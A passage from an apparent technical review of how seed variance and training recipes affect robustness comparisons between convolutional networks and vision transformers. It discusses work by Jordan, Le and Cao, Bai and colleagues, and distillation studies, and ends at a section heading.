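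Picard worries that researchers may select lucky seeds without meaning to. A team that adjusts its method many times and keeps the best result has also tried many seeds, and reviewers then favour the papers with the highest scores. The range of 1.8 points on CIFAR-10 is larger than the difference between two typical runs. In a sample of 10,000 from a normal distribution, the extremes lie almost four standard deviations from the mean, so we should expect a wide range even when most runs are close together.

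Coakley and Gundersen (2026), in *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, covered more architectures than Picard did. They ran 186 experiments with 100 seeds each on image classification and time-series forecasting. They define robustness as low variation in ordinary performance between runs, so their results do not concern resistance to corrupted or adversarial inputs. The size of this variation depended on both the architecture and the training recipe. After 10 epochs on CIFAR-10, the best and worst of 100 runs were 11.0 points apart for a 20-layer ResNet and 3.3 points apart for a small vision transformer. After 200 epochs, the ranges were 1.2 and 1.3 points. A standard deviation measured for one architecture and recipe may therefore be wrong for another.

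Coakley and Gundersen also tested whether scores follow a normal distribution, as simple statistical calculations assume. In image classification, 12 of 28 distributions deviated from normal, mostly by a small amount. In forecasting, 59 of 94 deviated, many of them substantially, and unusually bad runs were nearly three times as common as in image classification. Assuming a normal distribution is therefore more reasonable for image classifiers than for forecasting models, at least for ordinary performance.

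### Real differences and test-set noise

One trained network can score higher than another that makes just as many errors overall, if more of its errors happen to fall on images outside the test set. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, argues that this kind of luck explains most of the variation in ordinary accuracy between runs.

Jordan trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 60,000 times and split the test images in half. The quarter of runs that scored best on the first half scored only 0.02 points above average on the second. This is evidence against Picard's suggestion that some seeds are intrinsically better than others, at least for fully trained networks. Networks trained for only four epochs did differ in quality, as those that did well on one half tended to do well on the other.

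To separate real differences from luck, Jordan starts with the case in which a run's error on one image is independent of its errors on all others. Let $p_i$ be the share of runs that misclassify image $i$, and let $n$ be the number of test images. Independent errors would then give the test score a variance of $\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)$. Any variance beyond this means that some runs are better than others across many images. The estimate of the real variance is

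$$\hat{\sigma}^2_{\text{real}} = \frac{n}{n-1}\left(\mathrm{Var}(\text{test error}) - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(1-p_i)\right)$$

For fully trained CIFAR-10 networks, the standard deviation of test accuracy was 0.149 points, close to the 0.145 that independent errors alone would have produced. The estimated standard deviation of real quality was 0.033 points. Among 1,000 ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet, the standard deviations were 0.118 points for test accuracy and 0.034 for real quality, so real differences made up about 8% of the variance in test accuracy.

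Jordan found that this reply to Picard fails when the test images differ from the training images. The table gives the estimated standard deviation of real quality across the same 1,000 ResNet-18s.

| Test images | Real standard deviation between runs, in points |
|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 0.034 |
| ImageNet-V2, collected to resemble ImageNet | 0.071 |
| ObjectNet | 0.179 |
| ImageNet-R, which includes many sketch-like images | 0.181 |
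| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.257 |

The noise on the last three sets is five to eight times as large as on the validation set, and a larger test set would not remove it. It is still small in absolute terms. Jordan estimates that 50 runs would usually include a pair more than one point apart on ImageNet-Sketch, so chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap of several points on that test.

A similar calculation gives a stronger result for pixelated images. D'Amour and colleagues tested each run on a pixelated copy of the 50,000 validation images. At the average accuracy of 19.7%, independent errors would produce a standard deviation of at most 0.18 points, but the observed standard deviation was 2.4 points, so more than 99% of the variance comes from real differences in how well the networks handle severe pixelation. For brightness, independent errors could produce a standard deviation of up to 0.22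 points, compared with the observed 0.3, so chance may account for much of that smaller spread.

A run that does well on one kind of unfamiliar image does not necessarily do well on others. In Jordan's experiment, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch were the only pair of test sets on which runs' scores had more than a very weak correlation, and one score explained only 14% of the variance in the other. Jordan attributes this correlation to the sketches that both sets contain. Scores on ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet were almost uncorrelated. It would therefore be misleading to call one run more robust than another in general based on a single test.

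Researchers cannot remove this variation by controlling one source of randomness. Jordan multiplied a single initial weight by 1.001 and left everything else about a CIFAR-10 run unchanged. After 128 epochs, the altered and original networks classified 5.14% of test images differently, compared with 5.19% for networks trained with different seeds. Fixing the seed makes an experiment repeatable, but the result is still one draw from the distribution of possible results. For the same reason, giving two architectures the same seed is unlikely to make their results deviate from their averages in the same way.

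### Certified robustness across ten seeds

The largest reported variation is in certified robustness. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained a four-layer ResNet with ten seeds on each of two datasets: MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and a set of photographs of the Martian surface with or without frost. They then ran $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN, a program that tries to prove that no change to an image within an $\ell_\infty$ limit $\epsilon$ alters the network's classification. Each network's score is the share of 100 test images for which the program found a proof within five minutes.

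| Dataset | $\epsilon$ | Mean certified share | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 to 0.0008 | 77.3% to 48.4% | 4.9 to 6.3 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points |

The standard deviation of clean accuracy was only 0.057 points on MNIST and 0.198 on the Mars images. Certified robustness varied more on MNIST partly because it falls steeply as the limit $\epsilon$ rises. The mean share drops by about 30 points for each increase of 0.001, so a seed that changes the distance at which proofs succeed by only 0.001 could move the score by a similar amount. Seeds with fairly similar certified distances may therefore get very different scores at a fixed limit.

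The stopping rule also makes the contrast harder to interpret. Le and Cao ended each run once its test accuracy reached 99.4% on MNIST or 84% on the Mars images, which keeps clean accuracies close together but lets some seeds train longer than others. Yang and colleagues' experiments on ResNets suggest that training time can affect robustness, so the spread may combine the direct effect of the seed with that of training length. Some of the spread may also reflect how quickly the program can analyse each network, since an image without a proof after five minutes does not count as certified, even if no harmful alteration exists.

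Le and Cao doubt that Jordan's account of ordinary accuracy extends to certified robustness, and their MNIST results support them. If outcomes on the 100 images were independent, the standard deviation would be at most 5 points, but the observed values were 20 to 29. They also split the images into two halves and found that the networks' scores on the two halves had correlations of at least 0.966, so a seed that did well on one half nearly always did well on the other.

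The evidence from the Mars images is much weaker. At five of the six limits, the standard deviation was close to the 5 points that independent outcomes could produce. It was clearly larger than test-set noise would explain only at the limit of 0.0009. Correlations between halves ranged from 0.311 to 0.834, but ten networks are too few to estimate them well. The 95% interval for the lowest correlation extends from about −0.4 to 0.8, so the real differences between seeds could be absent or large.

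Le and Cao compare their figures with 11 papers on certified robustness, including LipNeXt. The largest improvements in those papers range from 2.04 to 9.85 points, and none of the papers gives a confidence interval. Le and Cao conclude that many of the improvements are no larger than the noise, but ten seeds of one small network are not enough to support that conclusion. They trained their networks with an ordinary loss function, whereas many of the methods in the 11 papers train networks specifically for certification, and networks trained that way may vary less. Le and Cao also use the largest standard deviation from each dataset, and at most limits the Mars figure is smaller than several of the published improvements. Their results are a good reason to repeat certification experiments, but do not measure the noise in the methods Le and Cao criticise.

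### Comparing two architectures under one recipe

Suppose researchers train architectures P and Q with the same recipe, using $n_P$ and $n_Q$ seeds. If the standard deviations between runs are $\sigma_P$ and $\sigma_Q$, the measured gap between the two averages has a standard error of

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_P^2}{n_P} + \frac{\sigma_Q^2}{n_Q}}$$

Take a case in which Q is truly 3 points more accurate on severely pixelated images, and both architectures vary as much as ResNet-50 did, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. With one run each, the standard error is $2.4\sqrt{2} \approx 3.4$ points, which is larger than the gap itself. Under a normal distribution, the chance that P comes out ahead is

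$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{3}{3.4}\right) \approx 0.19$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. Almost one comparison in five would put the architectures in the wrong order. The next table shows how repetition helps. Its last column gives the statistical power, which is the chance that a two-sided test at the 5% level detects the gap.

| Runs per architecture | Chance of the wrong order | Power |
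|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 14% |
| 3 | 6% | 33% |
| 5 | 2% | 51% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 80% |

These figures apply only if the researchers already know the standard deviation. If they have to estimate it from the same runs, they need about 11 runs per architecture for 80% power. The required number of runs is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so a gap of 6 points needs about three runs per architecture and a gap of 1 point needs about 90. Five runs per architecture may therefore be enough to rank the architectures correctly, but still leave a real gap statistically insignificant about half the time.

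Choosing the best run introduces a different error. If researchers train P ten times and report its highest score on pixelated images, that score will be about 3.7 points above P's average. P will then look better, on average, than a single run of Q, although Q is truly 3 points better. Choosing the run with the highest clean accuracy would cause less bias, because clean accuracy is so weakly related to accuracy on pixelated images, but for the same reason it would not help researchers find a robust run.

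Fine-tuning runs that start from the same pretrained checkpoint are not fully independent. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned all 30 of their BiT networks from one checkpoint, so the spread in their results includes variation from fine-tuning but not from pretraining. More fine-tuning runs would not show whether another pretraining run would have given a more robust starting point. In a separate experiment, they pretrained the language model BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times. Both stages affected how much the models relied on gender stereotypes. A comparison of pretrained architectures would ideally repeat both stages, but few groups can afford to pretrain large models several times.

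Severe pixelation was the noisiest of the corruptions in D'Amour and colleagues' table, and researchers more often report an average over all 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C. Averaging may reduce the noise considerably. If $k$ corruption scores each have standard deviation $\sigma$ and every pair has correlation $\rho$, their average has standard deviation

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho}$$

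If 15 scores were uncorrelated and each had a standard deviation of 2.4 points, their average would have a standard deviation of 0.6 points. If each pair had a correlation of 0.2, which 50 runs are too few to rule out, that would rise to 1.2 points. Comparing one run of each architecture would then rank two architectures with a true gap of 3 points in the wrong order about 4% of the time, compared with 19% for pixelation alone. The average probably varies even less, because most of the corruptions in the table varied by much less than 2.4 points. However, averaging does not reduce the noise in claims about a single corruption or an architecture's worst result.

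Even a precise average over seeds describes only one recipe, so variation between recipes remains a separate source of uncertainty.

### Rankings that held over three seeds

Variation between training runs does not always change how architectures compare. Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026) tested seven forecasting methods in *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, using four datasets that included air-quality and wind-turbine measurements. They simulated eight kinds of sensor fault, such as noise, drift and missing readings. They recorded each method's error on clean data and its error under the most damaging fault, then divided the second by the first to get what they call worst-scenario degradation. They trained five architectures with three seeds each and kept the other two methods fixed as references.

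The leading method was the same for all three seeds in each of the 12 combinations of dataset and measure. Agreement across three seeds is weak evidence for any single leader, because if two architectures were equally good, one of them would win all three times in a quarter of cases. Twelve such results are much harder to attribute to chance, even though they are not fully independent. Some of the leads were also large compared with the variation between seeds. On the wind-turbine data, the GRU, a type of recurrent network, had a degradation of between 1.06 and 1.08, while the next-best method's was always at least 1.13.

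Lower positions in the ranking varied more between seeds. PatchTST, a transformer that divides a time series into patches, had degradations of 1.38, 3.46 and 1.35 on the air-quality data with the three seeds, placing it fifth, last and fourth among the seven methods. Its error on clean data stayed between 0.330 and 0.338, so that measure alone would not have revealed the difference.

This jump arose at least partly because the seeds led to different model sizes and training settings being tested, since the search for these was repeated with each new seed. Windmann and colleagues examined the 14 PatchTST configurations whose validation error with the second seed was within 3% of the best. Four of them combined a wide internal representation with a high learning rate, and their average degradation was 2.39. The other ten averaged 1.33, with almost the same error on clean data. The search chose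 one of the four fragile configurations for the second seed and a narrower model with a lower learning rate for the other two seeds.

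## Exchanging training recipes between convolutional networks and transformers

In 2021, three research teams reported that vision transformers are more robust than convolutional networks. All three tested checkpoints that other groups had trained, so the models they compared differed in training recipe as well as architecture. Bai and colleagues instead trained both kinds of network themselves and applied parts of each one's recipe to the other. If the robustness gap comes from the recipe rather than the architecture, this exchange should close it.

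### Three comparisons of ready-made checkpoints

Bhojanapalli and colleagues compared ViT with the BiT family of ResNets, using checkpoints supplied by each family's designers. Some networks were trained only on ImageNet, while others were first trained on ImageNet-21k (about 12.8 million images) or JFT-300M (300 million). The table gives percent accuracy for one pair, ViT-L/16 (307 million parameters) and ResNet-101x3 (401 million), with ViT first. The PGD attack used eight steps and a limit of 1/255.

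| Pretraining data | Clean | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-A | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 76.5 / 80.3 | 49.3 / 53.4 | 6.7 / 9.1 | 13.0 / 7.3 |
| ImageNet-21k | 85.1 / 84.5 | 70.0 / 63.1 | 28.1 / 25.0 | 16.2 / 14.4 |
| JFT-300M | 87.1 / 86.3 | 76.1 / 69.2 | 44.0 / 40.2 | 19.7 / 19.5 |

On corrupted images, the ResNet leads the transformer by about four points without extra data and trails it by about seven with extra data, so the ordering depends on the pretraining data. The ordering on clean images also reverses, but after pretraining on the larger collections the two networks' clean accuracies differ by less than a point, too little to explain the transformer's seven-point lead on corrupted images.

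Under attack, extra data favours the ResNet instead. When both models trained on ImageNet alone, ViT-B/16 beat ResNet-101, which has about half as many parameters, by 14.3% to 2.0%. After pretraining on JFT-300M, ViT-B/16 lost by 5.4% to 8.1%. These attack results come from 1,000 images, so each difference has a sampling error of one to two points, and the smaller differences in the PGD column mean little.

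In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (Shao, Shi and colleagues, 2021), ViT-S/16 kept 48.1% accuracy under AutoAttack when each pixel value could change by at most 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, about a quarter of one step on the usual 0–255 scale. The best convolutional network kept 21.6%. At a limit of 0.01, every network was at or near zero. The ViT-S/16 had 49 million parameters and was pretrained on ImageNet-21k, while most of the convolutional networks were smaller and were trained only on ImageNet.

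Some transformers scored lower than a convolutional network in this test, so using attention did not guarantee a higher score. Swin-S, which restricts attention to small windows, scored 7.9%, and T2T-ViT-14, which merges neighbouring patches before its main blocks, scored 12.9%, compared with 13.2% for a ResNet-50 variant.

Shao and colleagues also certified the networks with randomized smoothing, after placing a trained denoiser in front of each one. At an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5, they certified 39.7% of images for ViT-S/16 and 26.8% for ResNet-50. But they found the denoiser harder to train for ResNets. With it, ViT-S/16 classified 64.8% of noisy images correctly and ResNet-50 classified 47.8%, so some of the gap in certified accuracy may come from the denoiser.

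Paul and Chen (2021), in *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners*, also compared ViT with BiT, both pretrained on ImageNet-21k. ViT-L/16 had a mean corruption error of 45.5, against 58.3 for BiT's ResNet-101x3. On ImageNet-A it scored 28.1%, which was 4.3 times the ResNet's accuracy. They credited attention and better pretraining, but acknowledged that ViT was trained with the Adam optimiser and dropout, while BiT was trained with SGD and no dropout. Dropout is a form of regularisation that randomly switches off parts of the network. In their own results, changing only the pretraining data from ImageNet to ImageNet-21k raised ViT-B/16's accuracy on ImageNet-A from 8.6% to 21.7%.

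The ImageNet-A result also conflicts with Bhojanapalli and colleagues' figures for what appear to be the same two networks. Both teams got 28.1% for ViT-L/16, but Paul and Chen's ratio implies about 6.5% for the ResNet, whereas Bhojanapalli and colleagues measured 25.0%. ViT's lead is therefore about 22 points in the first paper and about three in the second. A disagreement this large over one public checkpoint probably comes from the test procedure, such as image size or cropping, and exchanging training recipes would not correct that kind of error.

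The next table lists what differed between the networks in each study. Sizes are in millions of parameters.

| | Bhojanapalli and colleagues | Shao and colleagues | Paul and Chen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer sizes | 86–632 | 22–304 | 87–307 |
| Convolutional network sizes | 23–965 | 2–138 | 26–937 |
| Pretraining data | matched | different in most pairs | matched |
| Rest of the recipe | each designer's own | each designer's own | each designer's own |

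Bai and colleagues objected that the first two studies compared small convolutional networks with much larger transformers and trained them with different datasets, numbers of epochs and augmentation. The complaint about size and data fits Shao and colleagues better than Bhojanapalli and colleagues, whose largest ResNet had more parameters than any of their transformers. The complaint about epochs and augmentation applies to both studies. In a later version of their paper, Shao and colleagues defended tuning recipes separately, arguing that a shared recipe may handicap some networks.

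### The starting point of the exchange

Bai and colleagues matched ResNet-50 and DeiT-S in size, training data and number of epochs from the start, but not in optimiser, schedule or augmentation. They trained ResNet-50 with SGD, stepwise learning-rate cuts and no strong augmentation. For DeiT-S, they kept most of the usual recipe, including RandAugment, Mixup and CutMix, but left out random erasing, stochastic depth and repeated augmentation because these could over-regularise a network trained for only 100 epochs.

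Even this partial matching coincided with a much smaller gap under weak attacks. At the limit of 0.001, DeiT-S scored 22.1% under AutoAttack and ResNet-50 scored 17.8%, a gap of about four points. Shao and colleagues had found a gap of about 30 points, with 43.1% for a distilled DeiT-S and 13.2% for their ResNet-50 variant. The networks are almost the same size in both studies, so most of the difference between the studies probably comes from training or details of the attack.

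### Patch attacks

The Texture Patch Attack covers small parts of an image with textured patches, rather than changing every pixel slightly, and optimises their pattern to cause an error. Bai and colleagues allowed four patches covering at most 10% of the image. Accuracy under this attack was 47.7% for DeiT-S and 19.7% for ResNet-50.

They suspected that data augmentation explained the difference in robustness to patch attacks, because the rectangles that CutMix pastes into training images resemble such an attack. To test this, they trained ResNet-50 with every combination of DeiT-S's three augmentation methods.

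| Network and augmentation | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under patch attack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, none | 76.9% | 19.7% |
| ResNet-50, RandAugment | 77.5% | 24.3% |
| ResNet-50, Mixup | 75.9% | 31.5% |
| ResNet-50, CutMix | 77.2% | 49.1% |
| ResNet-50, RandAugment and Mixup | 75.7% | 31.7% |
| ResNet-50, RandAugment and CutMix | 76.7% | 52.4% |
| ResNet-50, Mixup and CutMix | 77.1% | 39.8% |
| ResNet-50, all three | 76.4% | 48.6% |
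| DeiT-S, all three | 76.8% | 47.7% |

CutMix alone removes the gap. In the closest comparison, where both networks use all three methods, ResNet-50 leads by 0.9 points. That margin could easily be noise, since each figure seems to come from a single run. With the best combination, ResNet-50 leads by 4.7 points, but Bai and colleagues picked that combination from eight and did not search for a better one for DeiT-S. With ten patches instead of four, the same ResNet-50 scored 34.5%, 5.6 points above DeiT-S.

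This is strong evidence that the original 28-point gap depended on the training recipe. Bai and colleagues did not train DeiT-S without CutMix, so the result does not show how it would perform that way. DeiT-S might still beat ResNet-50 when both are trained without any augmentation. In that case, a structural claim would hold for plain recipes but fail for recipes with CutMix.

### Adversarial training

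Attacks at a limit of 4/255 defeat both ResNet-50 and DeiT-S after ordinary training, so Bai and colleagues used adversarial training. ResNet-50 trained without problems using its own recipe, but DeiT-S with its own recipe reached only about 4% accuracy under a five-step attack. They concluded that images with both strong augmentation and adversarial changes were too hard for DeiT-S to learn from. Increasing the augmentation strength gradually over the first ten epochs raised its accuracy to about 44%.

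With this fix, DeiT-S reached 40.32% under PGD-100 and ResNet-50 reached 32.26%. Bai and colleagues then exchanged the recipes in both directions, and neither exchange helped. DeiT-S trained stably with SGD, stepwise learning-rate cuts and no strong augmentation, but its accuracy under attack fell to 31.9% and its clean accuracy fell by 6.6 points to 59.9%. ResNet-50's training collapsed with AdamW, and with the transformer's augmentation methods it became very unstable and sometimes collapsed.

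Replacing ReLU with GELU, the transformer's activation function, did help ResNet-50. Accuracy under PGD-100 rose from 32.26% to 40.27%, almost exactly DeiT-S's score. Under the stronger AutoAttack, it rose from 26.41% to 35.51%, compared with 35.50% for DeiT-S. Clean accuracy was also similar, at 67.4% for the modified ResNet-50 and 66.5% for DeiT-S. The table arranges the PGD-100 results by recipe.

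| Network | Convolutional recipe | Transformer recipe |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with ReLU | 32.3% | collapse with AdamW, instability with the augmentation |
| ResNet-50 with GELU | 40.3% | no result |
| DeiT-S with GELU | 31.9% | 40.3%, with gradual augmentation |

Bai and colleagues transferred two parts of the transformer's training recipe to ResNet-50, the optimiser and the augmentation, and both made adversarial training worse. Their only successful change was to the activation function, which is part of the architecture. These results do not support the wording of their conclusion that convolutional networks can match transformers if they "properly adopt Transformers' training recipes".

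Because the activation function is part of the architecture, the experiment supports a structural explanation of the eight-point gap. That explanation does not involve attention, since ResNet-50 with GELU has none and still matches DeiT-S. The result also agrees with Xie and colleagues' earlier work on ResNet-50, in which smooth activation functions improved adversarial training mostly through their effect on the gradients.

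The two networks tied at 40.3%, but each used its own recipe. ResNet-50 with GELU leads DeiT-S by 8.4 points on the convolutional recipe, while on the transformer recipe DeiT-S trains successfully and the standard ResNet-50 does not. Architecture and recipe therefore interact strongly, and the choice of a single shared recipe could decide which network wins. The claim that transformers are no more robust holds for the best tested version of each network, but the data do not show that the two are equal under the same training.

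*In Transformer We Trust?*, a 2026 survey of transformer failures, concludes from this work that vision transformers are more fragile than convolutional networks during adversarial training and need careful warm-up. In these experiments, however, DeiT-S needed warm-up only with strong augmentation, and ResNet-50 was just as fragile when trained with AdamW. Both networks were stable with the convolutional recipe but unstable with parts of the transformer recipe.

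Bai and colleagues suggest that DeiT-S did badly with SGD and light augmentation because gradients in attention layers are very uneven in size and because transformers overfit easily without strong augmentation. AdamW, they suggest, can correct for the uneven gradients by adjusting the step for each weight. They did not test the two explanations separately. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) points out that this comparison and similar ones measure performance without analysing the learning dynamics or the role of attention in adversarial training.

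### Corrupted, filtered and stylised images

The exchange gave a different result on shifted data. With their own recipes, DeiT-S beat ResNet-50 by 9.0 points on ImageNet-A, 9.9 points of corruption error on ImageNet-C and 4.7 points on Stylized-ImageNet. Bai and colleagues first trained ResNet-50 with the complete DeiT-S recipe. They then changed the schedule, optimiser and augmentation in turn, keeping each change only if it helped. In the table, lower is better for ImageNet-C.

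| Network and recipe | Clean | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C (mCE) | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, own recipe | 76.9% | 3.2% | 57.9 | 8.3% |
| ResNet-50, SGD, cosine schedule | 77.4% | 3.3% | 56.9 | 8.4% |
| ResNet-50, AdamW, cosine schedule | 76.4% | 3.1% | 59.3 | 8.1% |
| ResNet-50, SGD, cosine, RandAugment and Mixup | 75.7% | 6.3% | 52.3 | 10.8% |
| ResNet-50, SGD, cosine, all three augmentations | 76.4% | 5.5% | 54.0 | 9.1% |
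| ResNet-50, full DeiT-S recipe | 76.3% | 4.5% | 55.6 | 8.2% |
| DeiT-S, own recipe | 76.8% | 12.2% | 48.0 | 13.0% |

DeiT-S does better than ResNet-50 in every comparison. Its corruption error is 7.6 points lower when both networks use the full DeiT-S recipe, and 4.3 points lower when ResNet-50 uses its own best recipe. The second comparison favours ResNet-50, because Bai and colleagues chose its recipe using the same robustness tests and did no such search for DeiT-S.

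The recipe has a larger effect than the subtle one they describe. The best recipe closed 5.6 points of the 9.9-point gap on ImageNet-C (57%), 53% of the gap on Stylized-ImageNet, and about a third of the gap on ImageNet-A. Part of the remaining gap on ImageNet-A may reflect the test's construction from images that ResNet-50 misclassified.

The best augmentation also depends on the test. RandAugment with CutMix gave ResNet-50 its highest accuracy under patch attack, but a corruption error of 56.3, barely below the 56.9 it had without augmentation. On Stylized-ImageNet, the same combination lowered accuracy from 8.4% to 7.1%. A recipe that removes a gap on one test may therefore leave or widen it on another.

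Bai and colleagues did not report results on these images for ResNet-50 with GELU, although GELU had closed the gap under adversarial training. They also did not report results for DeiT-S trained with the convolutional recipe. The evidence that DeiT-S's lead is structural therefore comes only from transformers trained with AdamW and strong augmentation.

### Other sizes, longer training and a hybrid network

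A single pair of networks could be unusual, and Bai and colleagues do not report how much results vary between seeds, but they repeated the comparison at other sizes. DeiT-Mini (about 10 million parameters) was more robust than ResNet-18 (about 12 million) on all three tests. DeiT-S also beat a ResNet-101 twice its size, trained with the same recipe, by 3.4 points on ImageNet-A, 1.2 points of corruption error and 1.4 points on Stylized-ImageNet.

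They then trained both kinds of network for 300 epochs with the standard DeiT recipe.

| Test | DeiT-S | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | DeiT-B | ResNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 79.9% | 78.1% | 80.2% | 81.8% | 82.1% |
| ImageNet-A | 19.2% | 8.8% | 17.6% | 27.9% | 23.8% |
| ImageNet-C (mCE) | 42.8 | 50.3 | 45.8 | 38.0 | 40.8 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 15.1% | 9.5% | 11.9% | 17.9% | 13.6% |

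DeiT-S leads ResNet-50 by 10.4 points on ImageNet-A but leads ResNet-101, whose clean accuracy is close to its own, by only 1.6. Its lead in corruption error is 7.5 points over ResNet-50 and 3.0 over ResNet-101. DeiT-S leads whether researchers match the networks by size or by clean accuracy, but its margin depends heavily on that choice. A lead that recurs across network sizes and training lengths is unlikely to depend on a particular training run, even without repeated seeds.

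Bai and colleagues attribute the transformer's lead in robustness to "self-attention-like architectures" and built a hybrid network to support this. They fed the output of a late stage of ResNet-18 into DeiT-Mini and trained the resulting network, which has about 21 million parameters, with the DeiT recipe. The hybrid beat ResNet-50 by 1.1 points on ImageNet-A and 2.5 points on Stylized-ImageNet but was less robust than DeiT-S. With that recipe, DeiT-S led ResNet-50 by 7.7 and 4.8 points, so the hybrid closed about a seventh of the gap on ImageNet-A and about half of it on Stylized-ImageNet.

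Besides attention, the hybrid's transformer blocks add layer normalisation, GELU and an MLP, and its convolutional part is shallower than ResNet-50's. The hybrid therefore does not isolate the effect of attention, and the warning from Pinto and colleagues against crediting attention too readily applies to it. Later experiments with attention-free ResNets suggest that attention is not needed to close the gap.

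ResNet-50 is also a dated choice to represent all convolutional networks. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) examined 326 public models and compared transformers with convolutional networks from 2020 or later, matching them to within a million parameters. Both groups averaged 81% accuracy on clean images. On corrupted images, transformers kept 69% of that accuracy and convolutional networks kept 62%. On images from other domains, such as sketches, they kept 62% and 54%. Under adversarial attack they kept 20% and 11%, but that difference was not statistically significant.

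Hesse and colleagues' results are close to those of Bai and colleagues. Transformers did better on shifted data, and neither architecture was clearly better under attack. But the public models in this sample had been trained with many different recipes, and Hesse and colleagues advise caution because they could control fewer variables here than in their other comparisons. They also found that the recipe can matter far more than the choice between a convolutional network and a transformer. Among models available with both standard training and A1, Wightman and colleagues' 600-epoch recipe, the share of accuracy kept under attack was 12% with standard training and 47% with A1.

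### Distillation as a test

Distillation, in which a student network learns from a teacher network's predictions, is another way to transfer robustness between architectures. Bai and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with the DeiT recipe while minimising the difference between its category probabilities and those of DeiT-S. They then reversed the roles, making ResNet-50 the teacher and DeiT-S the student. The table compares each student with the same architecture trained without a teacher.

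| Network | Teacher | Clean | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C (mCE) | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | none | 76.3% | 4.5% | 55.6 | 8.2% |
| ResNet-50 | DeiT-S | 76.7% | 5.2% | 54.2 | 9.8% |
| DeiT-S | none | 76.8% | 12.2% | 48.0 | 13.0% |
| DeiT-S | ResNet-50 | 76.2% | 10.9% | 49.3 | 11.9% |

After distillation, the ResNet-50 student was still far less robust than its DeiT-S teacher, while the DeiT-S student was far more robust than its ResNet-50 teacher. Bai and colleagues infer that the transformer's robustness "arguably" lies in its architecture and cannot be transferred to ResNet-50 through training recipes or distillation.

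Comparing students with teachers overstates the second result. DeiT-S was slightly less robust with ResNet-50 as its teacher than with no teacher. In both directions, the teacher changed its student's corruption error by less than a fifth of the 7.6-point gap. This kind of distillation therefore had little effect on robustness, and a structural limit is only one of several possible reasons.

One possibility is that the teacher's predictions do not carry the information a student needs to become robust. The student learns how DeiT-S classifies training images, which do not include the test corruptions. Two networks can agree on nearly all of these images and still respond differently to snow or blur, much as D'Amour and colleagues' networks differed under corruption despite equal clean accuracy. A student of any architecture could therefore copy its teacher well on the training images without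 becoming robust.

Bai and colleagues generally trained for 100 epochs, which may also have been too few. Huang, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Are Large Kernels Better Teachers than Transformers for ConvNets?*, note that distillation needs unusually many epochs to reach its best results, and cite a ResNet-50 that reached 82.8% clean accuracy after 9,600 epochs.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the failure is specific to transformer teachers. They distilled three transformers and two modern convolutional networks into ResNet-50 for 120 epochs, with AdamW and a recipe close to DeiT's. One of the convolutional teachers, SLaK-T, uses kernels of up to 51×51 pixels. They repeated the experiment with a different student, ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network with 7×7 kernels and several design features borrowed from transformers. The table gives the corruption errors.

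| Teacher | Type | Teacher's mCE | ResNet-50 student | ConvNeXt-T student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | | | 54.9 | 44.7 |
| ViT-S | transformer | 47.2 | 53.2 | not tested |
| Swin-T | transformer | 46.1 | 53.5 | 45.0 |
| CSWin-T | transformer | 39.5 | 53.2 | 42.7 |
| ConvNeXt-T | convolutional | 42.0 | 52.4 | 43.2 |
| SLaK-T | convolutional | 41.2 | 52.1 | 42.0 |

ResNet-50 students scored between 52.1 and 53.5 with every teacher. SLaK-T contains no attention, yet its ResNet-50 student scored 10.9 points below it, a larger gap than the 6.2 points in Bai and colleagues' experiment. A teacher's failure to pass on its robustness therefore doesn't indicate that the robustness came from attention. For ResNet-50, results with the best convolutional teacher and the best transformer teacher differed by only 1.1 points, although Huang and colleagues stress that convolutional teachers did better.

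The choice of student mattered much more. Without a teacher, ConvNeXt-T's corruption error was 10.2 points lower than ResNet-50's, with almost the same recipe. This gap is larger than the 7.6 points between ResNet-50 and DeiT-S when both used the DeiT-S recipe. ConvNeXt-T's clean accuracy was also higher, at 81.0% against 76.1%, which accounts for some of the difference. A structural explanation would predict the rest, but both networks are convolutional, so convolution itself is not what makes ResNet-50 weak on corrupted images.

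Other experiments show that distillation can transfer robustness in some conditions. *Distilling Out-of-Distribution Robustness from Vision-Language Foundation Models* (2023) reports that distilling from a large CLIP transformer improved the student's robustness even when the student trained only on ordinary images. In the same setting, a ResNet-50 whose only robustness measure was AugMix also worked as a teacher. A robust teacher therefore does not need attention or a special architecture, and one failed attempt with DeiT-S does not show that robustness cannot be transferred.

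*Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) repeated the distillation from DeiT-S with two groups of students. On shifted data, ordinary ResNets again did worse than their teacher, while ResNets with three design changes taken from transformers, but no attention, consistently did better. The redesigned networks may owe most of their robustness to the new design rather than the teacher, so the experiment is better evidence about architecture than about distillation. It suggests that the structure of ordinary ResNets limited their robustness, and that design changes can overcome this limit without attention.

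## Which training conditions make a comparison fair

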